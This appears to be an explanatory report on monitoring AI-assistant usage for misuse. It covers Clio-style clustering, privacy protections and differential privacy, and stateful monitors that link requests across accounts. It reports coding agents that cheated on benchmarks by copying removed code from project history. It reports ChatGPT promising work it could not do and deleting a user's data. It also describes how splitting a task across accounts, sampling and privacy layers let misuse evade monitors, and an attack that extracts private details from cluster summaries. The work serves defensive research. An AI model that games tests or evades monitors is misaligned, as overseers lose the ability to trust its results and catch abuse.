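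Averages also hide isolated cases. If one conversation in a cluster of 200 scores 5 and the rest score 1, the average is 1.02. The published chart omits clusters with averages below 1.75 for clarity, so it would not have shown this one. The comparison can therefore reveal a kind of content that classifiers handle badly, but is unlikely to reveal a single dangerous user.

### Where harmful conversations disappear

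Harm can first be missed when the model extracts facets. The model may invent something, take slang or sarcasm literally, or fail to recognise a reference to recent news. A facet that describes the overall request also reduces the whole conversation to one description, and so to one point on the map. If a user asks nine questions about chemistry homework and one about a nerve agent, the conversation may well be placed among the homework unless the description mentions the nerve agent.

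K-means clustering assigns every conversation to the cluster with the nearest centre, so an unusual request is grouped with other conversations even if it resembles none of them. The cluster's title will probably not mention that request, because the other conversations have more in common with each other.

Titles can hide larger groups too. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 conversations in a cluster are fraudulent. The model that writes the title reads 50 random summaries, which will include one fraud on average and none about a third of the time. Even if it reads one, a model that follows its prompt correctly will leave the fraud out, because the title is supposed to reflect most of the summaries and not just one or two. The broader categories higher in the hierarchy are even less likely to mention it.

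Some harms are hard to find even if every stage works as designed. Clio can describe what users ask for but cannot determine why they want it. A user may lie about the purpose or split a project between different companies' models. Clio also has no information about what people do with the answers.

Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot prove that a pattern of behaviour is absent. Fraud, for example, may be spread among clusters about business emails instead of forming its own cluster. They also say that Clio is unsuitable for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

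### Systems that describe usage

Several comparable systems look for topics rather than harm. Tamkin and colleagues cite a study of 80,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which identified 25 broad categories of use. *Urania* (2025) follows much the same steps as Clio but adds a mathematical guarantee of privacy.

Google researchers have since dropped embeddings in *Calliope* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026). They call the existing pipeline lossy because it reduces each detailed description to a fixed-length list of numbers, groups the lists, and then tries to reconstruct each group's topic. Embedding models can also struggle with topics that arose after their training.

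In Calliope, a language model writes a short summary and a few keywords for each document. Software counts the keywords, and the model proposes topics from the most frequent ones. The model then assigns each summary to a topic, or to none if nothing fits, and repeats the process within each topic. In tests, a judge model choosing among several cluster descriptions matched documents to the right one more reliably with Calliope than with *Urania*. The test material included film reviews, news articles and customers' questions to a bank, but no logs from AI assistants. Processing the largest dataset cost about $175, compared with $40 for *Urania*, because Calliope's model handles each document several times.

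In monitoring, this design would let reviewers inspect the documents that fit no topic, whereas k-means assigns such outliers to ordinary clusters. But a rare harm would seldom produce a frequent keyword, so it would be unlikely to get its own topic. Cohen and colleagues did not test either point.

### Systems that look for harm

OpenAI has used clustering to study harm done by its own models. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method in which models look for conversations where the user's mood worsens, judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain it, and cluster the faults they find. Conversations where the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. The faults included promises of background work that ChatGPT could not do and code that deleted a user's data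 after an ambiguous request.

The models judge conversations before any clustering, so a fault doesn't have to stand out among millions of ordinary conversations. The method is poorly suited to finding misuse by users, though, since a fraudster who gets what they want has no reason to become upset. It did find one possible romance scam, in which the user wanted help with a message asking someone for a gift card. Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch, since the models flagged the conversation only because the draft expressed distress.

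Less is public about how OpenAI looks for patterns of misuse. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* quotes the company as saying it focuses on patterns of behaviour and not on isolated interactions. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*, a system called Private Safety Processing identifies patterns across related interactions while restricting staff access to the content. Finding such patterns does not necessarily involve clustering conversations by content. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the company banned a "cluster" of accounts linked to Rybar, a network of Russian origin, but "cluster" there means accounts with a common connection, not conversations with similar embeddings.

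Anthropic also summarised each of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, looked for patterns among them, and used those patterns to improve its classifiers. It had identified these accounts with its existing safeguards and investigations, so the exercise provides little evidence about misuse that both had missed.

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026), from an independent group at Carnegie Mellon University, applies similar techniques to agents. A model summarises each action an agent takes, and the tool computes embeddings of the summaries and plots them on a map. It compares groups, such as different models attempting the same tasks, and highlights areas where one group has many more actions than the others, rather than looking for large clusters. A person decides whether the difference is suspicious.

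The tool led the researchers to a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a test in which agents must rewrite code that the organisers have removed from a project. Some agents had copied the original code from the project's stored history. After the organisers fixed the flaw, the model MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. The tool also rediscovered a similar flaw in SWE-bench, another coding test, where the relevant actions made up only 2% of one model's total. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 a SWE-bench example without telling it what to look for, it described the action as routine.

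The researchers measured the average number of actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first confirmed case of cheating. ImpossibleBench, the third test, consists of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating.

| Order in which the reviewer reads | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
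| Clustering (HDBSCAN) | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The clustering method grouped actions from the other models or tasks, then ranked actions by how poorly they fitted those groups, with the worst fit first. On SWE-bench it did much worse than random order, even though the researchers had tuned it with the correct answers. It could not tell an odd one-off action from a habit peculiar to one model. Summaries helped most on SWE-bench, probably because they removed file and project names, which would otherwise have determined which actions looked alike.

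These figures assume that the reviewer is already looking at the group that cheated. Zhong and colleagues also warn that misbehaviour in only a few trajectories may form no visible cluster, and that the method loses much of its advantage when every group misbehaves equally. A provider could apply the method to users by comparing this month's conversations with last month's. A new spam campaign might then stand out, but one that had run at the same level in both months would not.

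## Privacy protections and the rare cases they hide

Tamkin and colleagues designed Clio so that analysts could learn about large groups of users without learning about any individual. Protections meant for ordinary users can therefore also hide fraud by someone working alone.

### Clio's four layers of protection

Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly to include anything that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15. Clio has four layers of protection against revealing it.

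Clio instructs the model that summarises each conversation to leave out personal details and all proper nouns. It discards clusters that contain too few conversations or accounts. It also instructs the model that writes the cluster titles and descriptions to omit private information. An auditor model rates each title and description from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). Clio removes clusters rated below 3, the rating for text that might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people.

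Each layer can also remove evidence of harm, such as evidence that several accounts are writing false invoices in the name of one building firm with 15 employees.

| Layer | What it removes | What can disappear with it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation summaries | Names, places and other proper nouns | The firm's name, which is the only link between the conversations |
| Minimum cluster sizes | Clusters with few conversations or accounts | The whole scheme, if only three accounts take part |
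| Cluster descriptions | Private details that the first layer missed | The victim, so analysts read only "write payment reminders for building work" |
| Auditor | Clusters whose description identifies someone | The whole scheme, if the description names the firm |

The summarising models also have instructions to be specific about harmful content, so their summaries should still identify a request for a fake invoice. The loss is greater when every request looks ordinary and only the shared target connects them.

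The auditor can remove a cluster because its description makes the victim too easy to identify. In the auditor's prompt, where higher scores mean better privacy, a request for help with a job application to a seafood restaurant in a named town rates 2, while questions about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris rate 5. A cluster of threats against a national politician might therefore stay in the results, while the auditor would probably remove a cluster of threats against a village councillor. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their protections may hide important clusters, including discussions of some public figures and organisations. A disturbing subject is not a reason for removal, and the prompt gives a 5 to a description of a user's severe suicidal thoughts because it identifies nobody.

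In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw conversations were rated 1 or 2, meaning they contained private information. After the first layer, the share fell to about 1.5%. Almost all the final cluster descriptions were rated 5, and the rest were rated 4.

The auditor produced all these ratings, so they are only as good as its judgement. It was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples. The researchers made the private half of that set by inserting invented details, such as names, addresses and financial information, into harmless cluster descriptions. The test therefore shows that the auditor detects such details, but less about whether it detects ordinary facts that identify someone only in combination.

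Tamkin and colleagues used four imperfect layers of privacy protection because they found it difficult to apply a formal guarantee to detailed written descriptions. They warn that the layers could fail together, which would make four layers less protective than they seem.

### Research runs and safety runs

In safety runs to detect misuse, Anthropic switches off both the auditor and the minimum cluster sizes. It can trace the results to individual accounts, and only a few authorised staff may see them, as with its account summaries. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* calls this setup "a different version of Clio".

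Tamkin and colleagues do not mention dropping the instructions to omit private details in safety runs. If the instructions still apply, staff could find the cluster of invoices but would have to open the conversations to learn that they all concerned one firm.

Evidence about one version is weak evidence about the other. The finding that no cluster contained private information applies to research runs, not to safety runs, which are meant to reveal individual accounts. If a published study of Claude's users includes no cluster about fraud, the privacy protections may have removed one, and Anthropic's safety staff may still know about the fraud from their own runs.

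Safety runs have gaps too, because they cover only part of the traffic from Anthropic's API and exclude some customers, such as trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements. They have no minimum cluster size, so one abuser's conversations can stay in the results, but only if k-means puts them in a cluster of their own.

### One abuser in a 1% sample

Clio usually works on a sample of conversations, which can hide an abuser before any privacy layer applies. Suppose that one person has 40 harmful conversations and the provider samples 1% of all conversations at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the 40 is

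1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

Clio receives none of this person's conversations in two runs out of three. It has about a 6% chance of receiving two or more, which it would need to detect any repetition.

Suppose the minimum cluster size is 50 conversations (an invented figure, since Anthropic does not publish its own) and the abuser has only 40. Those 40 could not form their own cluster, even if the provider sampled every conversation. A minimum number of accounts would also exclude a cluster that contained only this person. The conversations can remain in the results only as part of a larger cluster. If one harmful request were in a cluster of 200, the title would almost certainly describe the other 199.

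At the same sampling rate, a scheme would need about 5,000 conversations for 50 to be sampled on average. That would take 125 accounts as active as this one, all making requests similar enough to fall into a single cluster.

How a provider samples also matters. For some studies, Tamkin and colleagues sampled Claude's replies and kept each conversation that contained a sampled reply, which favours long conversations. If each of the abuser's 40 conversations contains 20 replies, a 1% sample of replies has about an 18% chance of including any given conversation. It would almost certainly include at least one of them, and about seven on average. Clio is therefore much more likely to receive some of the evidence, but seven is still far below 50.

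Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio "is not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns", which include such cases. They list this as one of the limits inherent in Clio's design, separately from the errors that better models might fix.

### A mathematical limit on one person's influence

Clio's protections depend on how well models follow instructions. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the published result. It requires a procedure with some randomness in it, usually because the software adds random noise to counts. Let M be the procedure, and let x and x′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. Let E be any event in the output, such as a cluster title that mentions nerve agents. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every event,

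Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

When ε is small, the output is almost equally likely with or without the record, so a reader can learn very little about the record. The term δ is a small allowance for cases that exceed the limit set by ε. If δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy.

The same limit applies to a monitor. Suppose that a record contains everything one user wrote, δ is zero and ε is 1. An analyst decides to investigate whenever the output includes a certain warning, which appears with probability 0.001 when the abuser is absent. With the abuser present, its probability is at most

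e¹ × 0.001 ≈ 0.0027

The analyst would see the warning in at most 27 of 10,000 runs when the abuser is present, compared with 10 of 10,000 when the abuser is absent. Using a better model to read the output could not improve on this, because the privacy guarantee also covers anything computed from the output. For the warning to appear 90% of the time when the abuser is present and only 0.1% of the time otherwise, ε would have to be at least ln 900, or about 6.8. An ε that large would allow one person's data to make an output 900 times more likely, which is weak protection for everyone else.

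A privacy guarantee strong enough to protect an innocent user therefore also prevents the system from reliably exposing a lone abuser. The limit is looser for groups, because the guarantee for m users replaces ε with mε. If seven accounts work together and ε = 1, the upper limit on the warning's probability exceeds 1 and so has no effect. A private system could in principle reveal a coordinated scheme reliably, but it isn't guaranteed to.

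### How Urania writes private summaries

Google researchers built *Urania* to find out whether a system like Clio could offer this guarantee and still be useful. It has four steps.

1. A model summarises each conversation, and an embedding model turns the summary into numbers, much as in Clio.
2. A differentially private version of k-means calculates cluster centres from the embeddings. The software then assigns each conversation to the nearest centre.
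3. The software adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips any cluster that then falls below a threshold. In the remaining clusters, a model chooses up to five keywords for each of a sample of conversations from a fixed list. The software counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent.
4. A model writes the cluster's title and description from those keywords alone.

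The last step is the main difference from Clio. The model that writes the description never reads the conversations or their summaries, so it cannot repeat a private detail from them even if it ignores its instructions.

Steps 2 and 3 use all of the privacy budget. If the clustering has parameters ε_c and δ_c, the noisy cluster sizes use ε_size, and the keyword counts use ε_hist, then the whole procedure is (ε_c + ε_size + ε_hist, δ_c)-differentially private. This assumes the keyword list reveals nothing private. The researchers can take the list from public data or build it from the conversations with another differentially private procedure, whose privacy loss adds to the total.

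The noise added in step 3 can hide a rare harm. Each conversation can raise up to five keyword counts by 1 each, so the noise has to be large enough to hide five changes. With ε_hist = 1, it shifts each count by about 5 on average. The lists in the experiments had about 200 keywords, and even if none of them occurred in a cluster, the noise would give five or six of them a count of 15 or more. A single conversation about explosives would add 1 to one count, a change too small to distinguish from the noise.

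The list might not include the word "explosives". When the researchers build the list from private conversations, they keep only keywords that occur in enough of them, so a term that only one abuser uses is very unlikely to be included.

*Urania* guarantees privacy for single conversations, not whole users. If ε is 1 for one conversation, the guarantee for a person with 40 conversations has ε = 40, which is almost no guarantee. The 0.0027 calculation therefore doesn't apply to a prolific abuser in *Urania*, although the thresholds and noise may well still hide one. The researchers leave protecting whole users as an open problem.

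### The cost in lost topics

To measure the loss of quality, the researchers wrote a simplified version of Clio, because Anthropic had not released the original. They ran *Urania* and the simplified Clio on a public collection of chats and counted how many of the simplified Clio's topics *Urania* also found. The table shows the results for one method of building the keyword list. The total includes 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for the list.

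| ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Total ε | Baseline topics found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | No limit | No limit | 90.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72.3% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 7.8% |

Without noise, *Urania* missed only about 9% of the baseline's topics, so most of the loss comes from the privacy protection. Even the strictest setting, a total ε of 5, is fairly loose, because one conversation can still make an output up to 148 times more likely.

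The private clustering caused much of the loss. As the privacy limit tightened, the clustering produced fewer usable centres and placed some centres so far from the data that no conversations were assigned to them. The number of final clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest private setting to about 300 at the strictest. The researchers suspect that the clustering leaves out certain types of conversation, but their evaluation could not show which. This is the most important gap for monitoring, because a system that loses minor topics first would also lose unusual forms of misuse first.

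Results on other measures looked much better. A language model that compared pairs of descriptions preferred the private one 62% to 70% of the time. But when a model scored the descriptions separately, both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5. The examples suggest that the preference means little, because the private descriptions can lose detail. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the baseline's title was about Russian language support, while the private title was about AI applications and open-source technology. The researchers think people might notice this loss more than the model did.

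They also tested how much each system leaked by trying to tell from the summaries whether a sensitive conversation was present. Of the 200 runs, half included one such conversation among ordinary ones. The AUC was 0.58 for the baseline and 0.53 for *Urania*. With only 100 runs of each kind, a difference of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. The test used no deliberate attack, so it could not show how well the baseline would resist one.

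### Copied details in cluster summaries

These protections can hide an abuser, but a pipeline with weaker ones can publish an innocent user's email address. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured how often this happens when summaries quote conversations. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics and planted "canaries" in many of them: invented email addresses, telephone numbers, street addresses and unusual phrases that he could search for later. Software grouped the conversations into 54 clusters and described each cluster by quoting representative examples.

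Only 51 of the 1,835 planted canaries (2.8%) leaked, so each user's own risk was fairly low. But 50 of the 52 clusters that contained canaries (96.2%) had at least one in their published description.

Mehta then added two protections. The software published only clusters with at least 25 conversations, and it deleted text that looked like an email address, telephone number, postcode or canary. No canary leaked after that, which shows that the software could delete strings it had a pattern for. Mehta notes that such patterns miss text that identifies a person by description. He did not test the two protections separately, so the effect of the minimum cluster size is unknown.

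The protections cut the number of published clusters by 41%, from 54 to 32. The published clusters still contained 1,699 of the 1,835 canaries, so if canaries were spread evenly, the 22 missing clusters held only about 7% of the conversations. Mehta's measure of similarity between conversations in a cluster hardly changed, at 0.662 compared with 0.653. A small, unusual group of abusers would be in one of the missing clusters, but a provider that looked only at the share of canaries kept and the similarity score might conclude that it had lost very little.

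Deleting contact details can also hinder an investigation. If ten accounts ask for messages that direct victims to the same telephone number, that number is the best evidence that the accounts are linked.

Clio does not quote conversations, so the 96.2% figure does not apply to it. Mehta's results are a warning mainly for simpler systems that illustrate each cluster with real examples.

### Extracting a diagnosis from Clio's output

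*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested Clio's design against a deliberate attack, using a copy built from the published description rather than the live system. The attacker knows a target's age, gender and one symptom, can add conversations to the traffic Clio analyses, and reads the published cluster descriptions to learn the target's illness.

The researchers wrote 100 artificial medical conversations and added each in turn to 1,000 real chats from a public collection. A model that had only the known facts, and no output from Clio, picked the correct illness from 47 possibilities 22% of the time.

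They ran the copy with four families of language models and tried two kinds of attack. In one, a model read all the cluster descriptions and always gave an answer. In the other, a simple text search answered only when it found a clear match. They switched the auditor off for both attacks and tested it separately.

| Models running Clio | Correct when always answering | Cases answered by text search | Share of those answers that were correct |
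|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |

Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts for Claude models, so the last row is the most relevant to the real system. The attack worked much less often there than with Qwen, but the attacker could be confident of any answer the text search returned.

The attack also became less effective as Clio processed more chats. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the text search gave an answer for 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% (two of the 100 targets) among 100,000. Anthropic has published studies of a million or more conversations, and a target's conversation might not be in the sample. Clio also requires a minimum number of accounts in each cluster, while the copy, according to its published outline, checks only the number of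 conversations. The risk to any one user therefore seems low, but Annamalai and colleagues consider even a few certain disclosures a serious breach.

The researchers gave the auditor 163 cluster descriptions from which they had extracted the correct illness, and it flagged none as a privacy violation. It gave more than half of them the top rating of 5, on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and gender are common information. A newer Claude model did no better as auditor. These results are compatible with the 98% accuracy that Tamkin and colleagues measured, because their test used inserted private details rather than the combinations of ordinary facts tested here.

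Whether these results count as a failure depends partly on the definition of private information. The prompt for summarising conversations forbids names, places and contact details, but does not mention age, gender or illness. An analyst who studies health questions would also need the descriptions to include illnesses. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the prompt's list is open-ended and that Tamkin and colleagues claimed much broader privacy protection.

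They also ran a test that avoids this dispute. The attack targeted 100 artificial requests for programming help, each containing an API key, which works like a password. It recovered 56 of the keys. However, each request had asked for the key to appear unchanged, which may have made the key more likely to stay in the summary.

Clio can expose a patient to an attacker while hiding an abuser from safety staff, because the attacker starts with more information. The attacker already knew whom to look for and could recognise the right cluster from the target's age and symptoms. Safety staff searching for an unknown abuser have no such facts, and the abuser's details may be in a cluster that nobody has reason to open.

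Differential privacy reduced the leak but did not stop it. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked a worst-case version of *Urania* running on Claude models, the share of extracted illnesses that were correct fell from 100% to 65% at ε = 50 and 48% at ε = 25. The noise sometimes put an unrelated illness into a description, so the attacker could no longer rely on the illnesses it listed. The formal guarantee is almost meaningless at such high values of ε, so the protection came from the practical effect of the noise. With Qwen models at ε = 50, every extracted illness was still correct.

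### Anthropic's reply and the outside researchers

The researchers reported the attack to Anthropic. They say the company commented on how feasible such an attack would be, acknowledged the overall risk, and described measures it was exploring, including better filtering of sensitive content in both kinds of summary and tighter limits on who can use Clio. Annamalai and colleagues doubt that these measures will be enough without a formal guarantee.

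In spring 2026 Anthropic, which has renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights", widened access by letting three outside research institutions design and run studies on Claude usage data. It has also published the exact outputs they received. An outside team audited the privacy of the shared data. According to Anthropic, the team could not identify any user or find a violation of the company's threat model, which lists the attacks the system should withstand.

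Annamalai and colleagues object that neither the audit nor the threat model considered an attacker who is an outside researcher or knows one. Such an attacker could learn what a study will cover, add conversations in advance and read the results when they appear. In their view, the protection now rests mainly on how hard it is to insert enough conversations, and they cite Anthropic's own reports of large-scale automated misuse as evidence that an attacker could do so.

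The outside institutions in the pilot worked with the privacy-protected output, which suits research on common uses of Claude. They could not have used it to test whether Anthropic is missing rare misuse, because that would require the account-level results that only authorised Anthropic staff may see.

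## Detecting misuse spread over many sessions or accounts

Reviewers who can read the summary of every account may still miss a project spread over several of them. Suppose a gang preparing an invoice fraud uses one account to ask for an invoice template in a building firm's style, another for an email announcing new bank details, and a third for a list of the firm's customers. Each summary covers one account, so reviewers would read three descriptions of ordinary office work.

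A better summariser would not solve this. "The user asked for an email announcing new bank details" is a complete and accurate summary of the second account, and would be just as accurate for an honest firm that had changed banks. Splitting a task among accounts can therefore defeat even an error-free monitor if it reads one transcript at a time.

### The limit on judging a single record

*The Oversight Gap* states this limit formally. It measures a monitor by its balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the harmful records it flags and the harmless records it lets through. Guessing gives 50%. Let P₁ be the probability distribution of the records that harmful activity produces, and P₀ the distribution for harmless activity. The total variation distance, TV(P₀, P₁), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ give to any one set of records. For every monitor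 that reads a single record,

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ · TV(P₀, P₁)

A monitor flags some set A of the possible records. Its balanced accuracy is ½ + ½[P₁(A) − P₀(A)], where P₁(A) and P₀(A) are the probabilities that harmful and harmless activity, respectively, produce a record in A. The difference in brackets can't exceed the total variation distance between P₁ and P₀. If that distance is 0.4, the best possible monitor reaches 70%. If it is zero, every record is equally likely under harmful and harmless activity, so no monitor can beat 50%, even with a summary of the record.

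The paper's experiments covered data leaks between customers of the same AI service, so the results apply only by analogy to misuse split across sessions or accounts. In each record, an assistant gives a user a personal detail that belongs either to that user or to another customer. A random draw decided which detail belonged to whom, so the statistical distance between records with and without a leak was exactly zero. In records of 2 to 64 turns, the monitors' average scores were between 49.6% and 50.3%, about what guessing would give. Longer records did not help, because nothing in the extra turns depended on whose detail the assistant had given.

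The monitors did much better when they could compare two related records. Software ran each request again after changing the other customer's data, and the monitors received both runs with an explicit rule to block the reply if the stated detail differed. Balanced accuracy rose to 90.0% on short records and 86.3% on records of 16 turns. Both the second run and the rule were necessary. With two runs but no rule, the monitors reached 65.8% on short records. When they had the rule but had to imagine the second run, they reached 50.4%.

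When the monitors had the option of marking a case as unverifiable, they used it for only 12.6% of the cases that nobody could have decided from a single record. A provider therefore can't expect a monitor to flag cases that require other records.

Results also depended on what the rule compared. A rule that compared only the requested detail caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Comparing everything caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of harmless records.

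In this experiment, the software could produce the related record by running the same request again, but a provider facing divided misuse has to find the gang's other two accounts among millions. The pieces of a real project may each leave weak evidence, though, which the provider can combine. Suppose a monitor finds 30% of an attacker's requests mildly suspicious, and 10% of everyone else's. If it flags those requests one at a time, its balanced accuracy is 60%. If the provider can correctly sort requests into groups of 20 that belong together, and flags every group with at least four mildly suspicious requests, it will flag about 89% of the attacker's groups and 13% of the harmless ones, for a balanced accuracy of 88%, assuming the requests' scores are independent.

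### A monitor that groups requests as they arrive

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that adds up such traces across accounts. They had in mind cases like the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic identified by combining evidence from separate agent sessions. The monitor is "stateful" because it keeps information from earlier requests, and "online" because it works as requests come in. It handles each request in five steps.

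1. An ordinary monitor reads the request with its context and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model computes the context's embedding, e.
3. Software compares e with the centre c of every existing cluster, using the dot product ⟨e, c⟩ as the measure of similarity. It adds the request to the most similar cluster and adjusts the centre, or starts a new cluster if none is similar enough.
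4. The cluster stores suspicious contexts with their scores, removes duplicates and ranks the rest by suspicion.
5. If the request has a high score, or the cluster has gathered enough evidence from other sessions, a second model reads the request together with the most suspicious stored contexts. It then allows or refuses the request.

"Enough evidence" means that the k highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a set total, and that at least k contexts each exceed a minimum score. In an invented example, k is 3, the total is 1.5 and the minimum is 0.4. Three requests from different accounts with scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.6 add up to 1.55, so the software calls the second model, although no single request came close to a refusal. The final version of the monitor also checks several related clusters, so requests from one project still count together if they fall into neighbouring clusters.

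The second model receives a structured summary of the cluster and a list of excerpts, each labelled with its score and session. Its instructions are to determine first whether the evidence comes from one session or several, and to give agreement between sessions much more weight than repetition within one. It should allow the request if the evidence is isolated, educational or defensive. Because the excerpts come from the raw record, they can include details that a summary would have left out.

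### Live grouping and periodic clustering

Clio also compares different accounts, but it clusters a batch of conversations that have already taken place.

| | Periodic clustering of summaries | Online stateful monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest response | After the next batch and a person's review | Before the request goes ahead |
| Work for a new request | Clustering the batch again | Comparing one request with the current cluster centres |
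| What it keeps | A short description of every sampled conversation | Cluster centres and the most suspicious contexts |
| Who judges a group | An analyst who browses titles and statistics | A model that reads excerpts |

Brown and colleagues compare how much computation three methods need for each request, given N stored transcripts and M clusters. The computation grows with N² for clustering everything again, and with N for searching for the most similar transcripts. Their own method compares the request with the M cluster centres and then sorts the results. With 100,000 transcripts in 1,000 clusters, reclustering would take about 5 billion comparisons, searching would take 100,000, and their method would take 1,000. Clio would need fewer than 5 billion because k-means does not compare every pair of conversations, but running it again for every request would still be far too slow.

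The online monitor is fast partly because it discards most of what it reads, which limits what it can find. In the spam network that Clio revealed, no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. An ordinary monitor would probably give each request a score near zero, so the cluster would never look suspicious enough to be passed to the second model. Clio could find the network because it groups similar conversations whether or not they look harmful. The online monitor is better at detecting a project that consists of a few mildly suspicious requests, since it scores every request while Clio usually works on a sample.

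### Results in simulated traffic

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues had AI agents attempt hacking exercises divided among accounts. They scattered the resulting conversations among 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones, taken from records of coding agents and web tasks. One stream contained 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. The researchers used 50 attacks and drew new harmless traffic five times. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, made all the judgements for both the online monitor and an ordinary monitor that read transcripts one at a time. The researchers counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one harmful request from it.

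| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Online stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Online stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Memory of other accounts helped in both conditions. But the ordinary monitor still caught more than half of the campaigns, so the pieces of these attacks were at least partly distinguishable from harmless work. The experiment therefore shows what a monitor can do with faint traces, but doesn't test the case in which the total variation distance is zero.

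The online monitor also acted sooner. At the higher level of harmless traffic, one of its settings caught 85.0% of campaigns and allowed 25.4 harmful steps before detection, while the ordinary monitor caught 68.3% and allowed 37.2. The online monitor's delay was therefore about 30% shorter, but the researchers counted a missed campaign at its full length, so part of the improvement comes from catching more campaigns rather than catching the same ones earlier. At this setting, the online monitor also interrupted 4.30% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor would have had to interrupt 9.01% to catch as many campaigns.

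The added delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic, because those requests needed only a score and a comparison with the cluster centres. The rest had to wait for the second model.

Brown and colleagues report that the advantage persists but narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table does not clearly show this narrowing. The online monitor led by 6 to 12 percentage points at the lower level of harmless traffic and by about 11 at the higher level, and the false-positive rates differ between the two levels. A narrowing would still make sense, because more harmless requests would fall into each cluster and could displace harmful ones from the few places in the second model's prompt. Real services probably have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Even at a false-positive rate of 1.47%, a provider with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly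 interrupt 14,700 of them.

Six testers then spent two months trying to misuse successive versions of the system, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that ambiguous contexts could stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause many false alarms. In response, the researchers removed duplicates and showed the second model only the most suspicious contexts.

Unexpectedly, the monitor in this exercise also caught many ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same attempt in different accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off. The extra evidence therefore seems to come from other sessions, and a longer transcript would not have replaced it.

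### Following one user across sessions

A provider can link all the sessions of one account, so it doesn't have to guess which requests belong together. This would not reveal the invoice gang, but it does cover a project that one user spreads over many conversations.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) and *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) link queries in this way. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) links only the steps of one trajectory.

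| Study | What it links | What it stores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, 2025 | All queries from one account | Up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts | AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with one model and from 0.76 to 0.79 with another |
| Isak and Dressman | All sessions under one user ID | A yes-or-no list of capabilities the user has obtained | Recall of 75.0%, against 44.6% when a model judged each session alone |
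| Pramod and colleagues | Steps within one trajectory | Nothing from other sessions | AUC of 0.95 on split tasks, but at best about half of first flags came at the right time |

The 2025 benchmark starts from questions that a person would need a strong model to answer. The researchers generated 4,800 candidates and kept about 1%, requiring that weak models get the question wrong, safety-trained models refuse it, and strong models willing to answer agree on the answer. Simulated harmful users asked for pieces of these questions, while simulated harmless users asked for pieces of similar questions that models answer freely. The comparison is demanding because both groups asked about sensitive subjects, whereas most real users don't ask about biosecurity or hacking.

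Each simulated user had between 10 and 400 prompts. Software scored each prompt individually, kept the 30 with the highest scores and gave them to a classifier together. The stored prompts helped Llama-3-70B, a general-purpose model, much more than they helped Llama-Guard, a smaller safety classifier that the researchers had trained on the same kind of attack. Llama-Guard was better than Llama-3-70B at classifying single prompts but worse at classifying 30 at once.

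Isak and Dressman object to choosing which evidence to keep by how suspicious it looks. A copied login page may look harmless when a user asks for it, and become evidence of phishing only when the same user later obtains a misleading email. A monitor that keeps only the most suspicious prompts may have discarded the login page request by then.

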